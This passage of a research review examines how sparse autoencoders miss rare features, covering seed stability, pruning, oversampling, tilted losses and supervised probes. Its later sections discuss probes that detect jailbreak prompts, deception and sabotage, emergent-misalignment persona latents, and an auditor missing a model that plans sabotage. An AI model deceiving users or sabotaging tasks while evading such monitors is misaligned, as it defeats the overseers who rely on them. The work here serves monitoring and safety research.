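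Rare latents have no advantage when the seeds differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and used the same 0.7 threshold for a match. Latents that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for latents that almost always did. This is the opposite of the pattern in the pruning study, and it is what we would expect if rare latents stay closer to their starting points. However, firing rate is a weak predictor of whether a latent is stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, Lim and colleagues could pick the stable one from firing rate alone 61% of the time on Pythia-70M and about 49% of the time on GPT-2 small, compared with 50% for guessing. Paulo and Belrose found that the very rarest latents matched no other seed, but many unmatched latents fired more often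 than matched ones.

Lim and colleagues had more success with crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents tended to be the stable ones, and this measure identified the stable latent 82% of the time. One explanation they offer is that isolated latents may arise by chance from the random initialization.

### Other limits of the pruning study

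The rare latents in this study are not very rare. With 64 of 9,216 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on 1 token in 144. Borobia and colleagues measured firing rates on 300,000 tokens, so a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens would fire about three times in their sample. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens, the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, would have only a 12% chance of appearing in the training text.

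A higher survival rate also doesn't mean that the pruned model predicts text better. With 20% of Gemma 3's weights removed, 83.9% of latents survived under Wanda and 73.2% under magnitude pruning, but perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, was 286 under Wanda and 94 under magnitude pruning.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether surviving latents affect the model's predictions more. They took the 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, switched each one off, and measured how much the predictions changed. The effects differed by at most 1.2%. They conclude that whether a direction survives does not predict its causal importance.

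That test probably couldn't have found a difference. It switched off each latent by replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that latent, then compared the predictions with the original ones. The reconstruction left more than a third of the variance unexplained, and this error changes the predictions whichever latent is off. Most latents are also inactive on most tokens, so switching them off usually does nothing. The nearly identical scores, such as 0.695 and 0.696 in Gemma 3, probably come almost entirely from reconstruction error. Subtracting the effect of the full reconstruction would make the test fairer.

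### How rare directions could survive while rare groups suffer

Pruned networks often do worse on rare classes and groups. This could happen even if the directions of rare features do survive pruning, because a cosine match ignores how strongly a feature is active. If pruning cut the forgery feature's strength from 1 to 0.3 without changing its direction, the cosine match would still be perfect. But later layers might no longer respond to the feature, and the model would fail on forged contracts. Pruning could also leave the features intact in the middle of the network but damage the later layers that use them.

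Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, found a related gap between representation and use. They applied published SAEs to pruned models without retraining the SAEs, which avoids the problem of starting points. One score measured how well the SAEs' reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, removing half the weights by magnitude lowered this score only from 0.99 to 0.96. Another score measured how well switching off latents removed an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The same pruning lowered that score from 0.30 to 0.13, while pruning with Wanda lowered it to 0.24. They did not separate rare latents from common ones, so their results don't show which lost more.

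A rare latent may also represent something very different from a rare class. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 38.9% of automatic explanations of the unstable latents, which tended to be rarer, mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A latent for a particular word fragment may depend mostly on the token itself and little on the layers that pruning damages. Recognising a blond man, by contrast, takes many steps of processing, and pruning could disrupt any of them.

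### Experiments that could settle it

The quickest way to check for a shared seed is to compare the index numbers of matched latents. If two dictionaries share a seed, latent 2,782 starts in the same direction in both, so matched latents will often have the same number. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs from dictionaries trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, and two of the pairs have identical numbers. With at least 16,384 latents in each dictionary, two identical numbers would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries had started from the same weights. Borobia and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can run the same check on their dictionaries. Checking whether matched latents fire on the same tokens would be less useful, because a shared seed would also give them similar encoders.

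If the seeds turn out to be the same, the next step is to train two dictionaries on the unpruned model with the same seed but different text. If the rare latents still match better than the common ones, pruning can't be the cause. Researchers could then compare pruned and unpruned models using different seeds, and divide each group's match rate by that group's match rate between different seeds on the unpruned model. This would need much longer training, because at a match rate of 2.8%, only about 260 of Gemma 3's 9,216 latents would have a match, too few to detect any but a large difference between the groups.

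A test with planted features would avoid the need to match latents. Researchers could teach a small model invented facts that occur at known rates, from once in a thousand tokens to once in a million, and then prune it. For each fact, they could train a simple classifier on the activations before and after pruning to see whether the information is still there and how strong it is. They could then ask the model about the fact to see whether it can still use that information. Planting facts that are equally strong but differ in frequency would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of weakness.

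## Attempts to recover rare safety-relevant features

Most of the evidence so far comes from checking which features an SAE's dictionary lacks. Researchers can test more directly whether rarity causes these gaps by making a concept more frequent in the SAE's training text, or by giving its occurrences more weight in the loss, while leaving the language model unchanged. If a latent for the concept then appears, the model already represented the concept, and rarity was at least part of the reason the SAE had missed it. If none appears, rarity was probably not the main obstacle.

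### Adding text on a chosen topic

In September 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that were specific to one hazardous area of biology. They found few, even in the 34-million-latent dictionary, and the most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general. They then added synthetic text about the topic to the SAE's training data. After that, the most important latent for predicting harmful prompts on the topic responded to a specific dangerous activity, and another important latent was similarly narrow.

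We would expect this if rarity had kept those latents out. But the note is only a few paragraphs long, and the researchers ask readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They don't say how much text they added or how many specific latents they had before and after adding it. Latents also vary from run to run, so a second run without the extra text might have produced some of them by chance.

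If the effect is real, oversampling can produce a missing latent with very little computation. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens, the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary, appears about 670 times in 8 billion tokens. A few thousand short passages could therefore lift an almost absent concept past the threshold, assuming the SAE learns as much from them as from natural text. Enlarging the dictionary to reach very rare concepts could take thousands of times more computation.

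Changing the type of text an SAE is trained on can have a similar effect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on a model's pretraining text had no latents for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data did. The refusal latents that He and colleagues found with web text may be an exception.

More exposure to a rare concept doesn't always improve the latent that detects it. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for latents that detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. The published dictionaries for that model had been trained only on web text formatted as user prompts. Fine-tuning them on the model's own conversations made the best single latent noticeably better at detection. The researchers then added the prompts from their detection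 experiment to the fine-tuning text, repeating them various numbers of times, and saw no significant further gain. The results were noisy, but they suggest that something besides rarity limits this latent. One possibility the researchers raise is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single feature.

### Finding more text from a small sample

Someone worried about a rare concept may have only a few examples of it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use those examples to find more, then fine-tune a general dictionary on the text they find to produce a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder. In one experiment, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers. A retrieval model converted this sample and the documents of a large web collection into vectors that represent their meaning, and selected the documents most similar to the sample, 13.9 million tokens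 in all. They then fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B on that text. Searching by meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially when they tested the dictionary on physics text of a different kind.

To measure coverage of rare concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes as the model's next token, then checked what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens than a control dictionary fine-tuned on general web text, and the additional tokens were often physics terms. Because the control also had extra training, this is good evidence that the choice of text caused the difference. It is weaker evidence that the specialized dictionary represents more rare concepts, because a latent that promotes "boson" might represent bosons or just technical vocabulary.

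Their best-known result is a 12.5-point gain in a test of gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it learned to rely on gender. They then used SAEs to find the latents behind its decisions and switched off those that carried gender. For the specialized version, they retrieved 8 million tokens of text using just five biographies. The table shows accuracy on the group that did worst, such as male nurses:

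| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No latents switched off | 24.4% | – |
| General dictionary | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized dictionary | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General dictionary cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized version of the cut dictionary | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The advantage over the full general dictionary almost disappeared after retraining. Gender is also not a rare concept, and the table has no dictionary fine-tuned on the same amount of general text, so some of the gain could come from extra training. The task may also be easy, since interpretability researcher Sam Marks points out that just deleting gendered words works well on it. The last two rows are more relevant to missing latents. Fine-tuning on related text made up for most of the damage from removing seven-eighths of the dictionary's latents.

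Muhamed and colleagues repeated the retrieval experiment with toxic text and got similar results. They mentioned detecting deception as a possible use but left safety applications to future work.

### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed inputs

Some concepts are rare even within text about one subject, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. For a batch of N examples with ordinary losses Lᵢ, the tilted loss is

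tilted loss = (1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(t · Lᵢ) )

The tilt t controls how much weight the highest-loss examples get. When t is close to zero, the objective is close to the average loss, and when t is very large, it is close to the largest loss in the batch. Each update weights an example's gradient in proportion to exp(t · Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is that example's loss.

Suppose a dictionary has no forgery latent, and a batch contains three tokens. The SAE reconstructs two of them fairly well, with losses of 0.05 and 0.20. The third is from the forged contract and has a loss of 0.81, ignoring the sparsity penalty:

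| Tilt | Weight of the 0.05 token | Weight of the 0.20 token | Weight of the forgery token | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.353 |
| 1 | 23.3% | 27.0% | 49.7% | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.700 |

Muhamed and colleagues used a tilt of a billion to train a sparse autoencoder with 64 latents on a tiny language model of children's stories. At that setting, training depends almost entirely on the example with the largest error in each batch. The tilt reduced the error on rare tokens and the largest error overall, but slightly increased the average error.

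On physics text, more tilt also shifted coverage toward rare tokens. But Muhamed and colleagues rescaled each dictionary's total coverage to 100%, so part of the shift could come from covering fewer common tokens. The tilted latents were easier to explain and tended to be broader, which the researchers describe as giving up some precision to miss fewer concepts. A tilted dictionary might therefore have a latent for fraud in general but none for forgery.

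The tilt weakens the effect of frequency but doesn't remove it, because it only reweights examples within a batch. If forgery occurs on 1 token in 100,000, about 4% of batches of 4,096 tokens contain it. A high tilt could multiply the influence of a forgery token in those batches by up to 4,096, but the SAE learns nothing about forgery from the other batches. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would appear in roughly one batch in 3,000.

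The tilt also gives more weight to any badly reconstructed input, whatever the reason for the error. In models with massive activations, the worst-reconstructed token in a batch would often be the first token of some text, and a strongly tilted SAE might learn to reconstruct little else unless researchers excluded those tokens.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also reweights the loss, but to make each latent represent a single concept. In its synthetic tests, the advantage appears when features are active often, whereas the safety-relevant features of concern here are rarely active.

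### Training on a whole domain, and what it costs

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the general dictionary unchanged and train a small second dictionary on the first one's errors. They add the two outputs to reconstruct an activation. On the forged contract, the general dictionary's error points almost exactly along the missing forgery direction, so the second dictionary would have little else to learn there.

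They compared this with other ways of adapting a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B, using a billion tokens per domain. Every method except full fine-tuning added 1,024 latents. The figures are the share of variance explained:

| Method | General text | United Nations debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Second dictionary trained on the errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| New latents trained alongside the old ones | 0.716 | 0.774 |
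| Latents copied from a fine-tuned version | 0.719 | 0.703 |
| Fine-tuning the whole dictionary | 0.515 | 0.850 |

The second dictionary improved reconstruction most on the text that the original reconstructed worst. The original was trained on educational web pages, mostly in English, and explained only 0.348 of the variance on Japanese text and 0.455 on Russian. Adding the new latents raised these figures to 0.695 and 0.725. Extra capacity probably explains little of this gain, since only five of the new latents were active on an average token. On the UN debates, raising that number from five to 50 increased the variance explained only from 0.774 to 0.798.

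Full fine-tuning gave the best results on the domain but badly damaged the rest of the dictionary, as the allocation model predicts. When the training text consists entirely of UN debates, most other features almost never occur, so the SAE lowers its loss by reusing their latents. Mixing in a little text on one topic should do far less harm. If it replaces 1% of the data, every other concept becomes only 1% rarer, and only those close to the threshold are at risk. But Anthropic's note doesn't report the effect on other latents.

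A separate dictionary avoids this competition, but it needs a lot of data. Koriagin and colleagues found that training one on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly formed latents fired where they shouldn't. Very few dangerous topics would have that much natural text, so this method would probably require synthetic text too.

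*Resurrecting the Salmon* goes further and drops the general dictionary. Its dictionaries, trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, explained 15–20% more variance on medical text than Gemma Scope dictionaries of similar size. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison activated on words such as "often" and "a". These latents are selected examples, and a comparison on medical text favours the medical dictionaries.

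Researchers have also trained SAEs specifically for chat models and for safety topics, though without isolating the effect of rarity:

- Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, train on whole conversations in sequence instead of joining unrelated texts into blocks. On a small Llama chat model, 21.1% of their latents counted as high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two standard methods.
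- Weng and colleagues published explanations of 1,758 latents from their safety-trained SAEs, but all the settings they compared used the same kind of training text, so they don't show whether that text helped.

### Learning the style of the text

Synthetic passages about a dangerous topic may share a format, tone and stock phrases because one language model wrote them. An SAE could learn a latent for that style, or for the style and topic together, and the latent might not fire when a person discusses the topic. The risk is greater if L0 is too low, because an SAE then tends to merge features that usually occur together.

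Muhamed and colleagues saw something similar with real text. When they trained repeatedly on their small physics sample, the dictionary improved on other physics papers but got worse on physics questions and answers, apparently because it had fitted the layout of papers. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was for question marks, in a dataset where only the harmless prompts included questions.

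Anyone who oversamples a topic with model-written text can check whether the new latents represent the topic or the writing style by testing them on human-written text. They can also have the same language model write harmless passages from similar instructions. A latent for the topic should not activate on those passages, so activation would suggest that the latent represents the style.

### Dangers that nobody has named

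Oversampling and retrieval both require someone to choose a topic, so they can't help with a danger nobody has thought of. This is a serious limit, because Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage in discovering unknown concepts. They distinguish tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce concepts as output. Detecting forgery starts from a known concept, while asking which concepts predict that a headline will attract readers produces concepts that nobody specified, though they may be familiar ones such as surprise.

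People often know which subject to search but not which concept to look for. The Anthropic researchers chose an area of biology, but they didn't choose the latents that appeared. Someone could similarly oversample transcripts of AI agents working without supervision and see what new latents form, though this would still miss dangers outside the chosen subject.

A general dictionary sometimes contains an important latent that nobody targeted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) investigated why models trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begin to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Its dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on ordinary pretraining text, contained latents for personas, including a toxic one, that controlled the misbehaviour. Toxic characters are probably common in novels and online arguments, though, so this doesn't show that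 a general dictionary would contain a rare safety concept.

Two methods might help SAEs learn rare features without researchers choosing a topic first: the tilted loss, if applied to general text, and BeFOND, which compensates for slow learning. Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on *SynthSAEBench* with one latent for each of the 16,384 features, and it detected the rarest quarter of them better than every other method in the comparison. In a simplified analysis, they also show that the Adam optimizer only partly solves the problem of slow learning, because a feature a thousand times rarer than another still takes at least about 32 times as long to learn. On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND's best single latents detected labelled concepts with 78.9% accuracy, versus 77.4% for the best standard design trained on the same amount of text. That average doesn't show whether BeFOND detected rare concepts better.

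Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing varied activations instead of varied topics. From each pool of activations, they kept the ones furthest from those already selected. The resulting latents were easier to describe than those from random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method also favoured unusually large activations, and the researchers didn't test whether it made rare concepts more likely to get a latent.

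Researchers can also look for signs of a missing latent. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs activate more latents than usual and often have larger reconstruction errors. If the autoencoder had no forgery latent, the forged contract would have an unusually large error, so a monitor could flag it. But the error wouldn't identify forgery as the reason because, as Muhamed and colleagues point out, a large error doesn't distinguish one rare concept from another.

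### Supervised probes

For a known concept, researchers can skip the SAE and train a probe, which is a classifier that takes the model's activations directly as input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If forgery has a direction in the activations, a probe can find it whether or not an SAE has a latent for it.

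Probes need labelled examples, but they don't depend on how often a concept appears in web text, because whoever trains the probe chooses the examples and can make half of them positive. Training a probe is in effect an extreme form of oversampling, with all of the probe's capacity devoted to one concept.

In the harmful-request experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 4,000 examples and tested it on new datasets with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that it had not seen. The probe scored 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranked above every harmless one. Single latents did worse, even after fine-tuning on chat data. Groups of five or more latents came close but transferred less well to the new datasets.

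The SAE had also lost some relevant information. Probes trained on its reconstructions instead of the original activations performed worse on the new datasets, by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with one fine-tuned on chat. Training on more suitable text therefore recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

Larger comparisons had similar results. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 113 detection tasks by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform those trained on activations, even when data or positive examples were scarce. In another 2025 study, by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting 500 concepts.

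More recent work applies probes to the most safety-relevant behaviours. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent and high-stakes conversations, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. It also tests larger probes that read many tokens and layers at once. It compares the probe's scores when the model's answer begins with "Yes" and with "No" to cancel out the effect of context.

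The need for labels may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since a few positive examples can be enough to train a reliable probe, according to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). But those examples still have to resemble the behavior the probe is meant to detect. Lies that researchers instruct a model to tell may look different inside the model from lies it tells without being instructed to, and a probe trained only on instructed lies could miss the uninstructed ones.

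SAEs and probes can also be used together. Smith and colleagues used the question-mark latent to find a flaw in their data, which they fixed before training the final probes. Otherwise the probes might have learned to detect punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws using simpler methods, so finding them doesn't require an SAE.

### When a missing latent matters for monitoring

If researchers know what they want to detect and can collect examples, a missing latent is mostly an inconvenience. They can train a probe or oversample the topic, and several existing latents together may already express the concept. Rare behaviour is still hard to monitor, even with a good detector. If a model deceives its users in 1 response out of 100,000, a monitor that catches 99% of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest responses would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case,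 whether it used a latent or a probe.

A missing latent matters more when people can't collect examples that isolate the concept. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Marks argues that most of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, and attributes only about 35% of it to discovering unexpected problems. For example, a model might output what it believes is correct, or what it expects people to believe is correct. The two answers are the same whenever people are right, so a probe trained on those answers could learn either concept. Separate latents for the two could help distinguish them. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put enough effort into creating the data.

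The greatest risk comes from treating a dictionary as a complete list of what a model represents. An auditor might run a model on thousands of conversations, find that no latent related to sabotage activates, and conclude that the model isn't planning any. But if the dictionary has no such latent, the auditor would get the same result even if the model were planning sabotage. To check whether the dictionary has one, the auditor could add a few conversations in which a model is known to be sabotaging its task and see whether any latent responds. That only works for dangers the auditor has thought of, so it would also make sense to read the conversations with the largest reconstruction errors.
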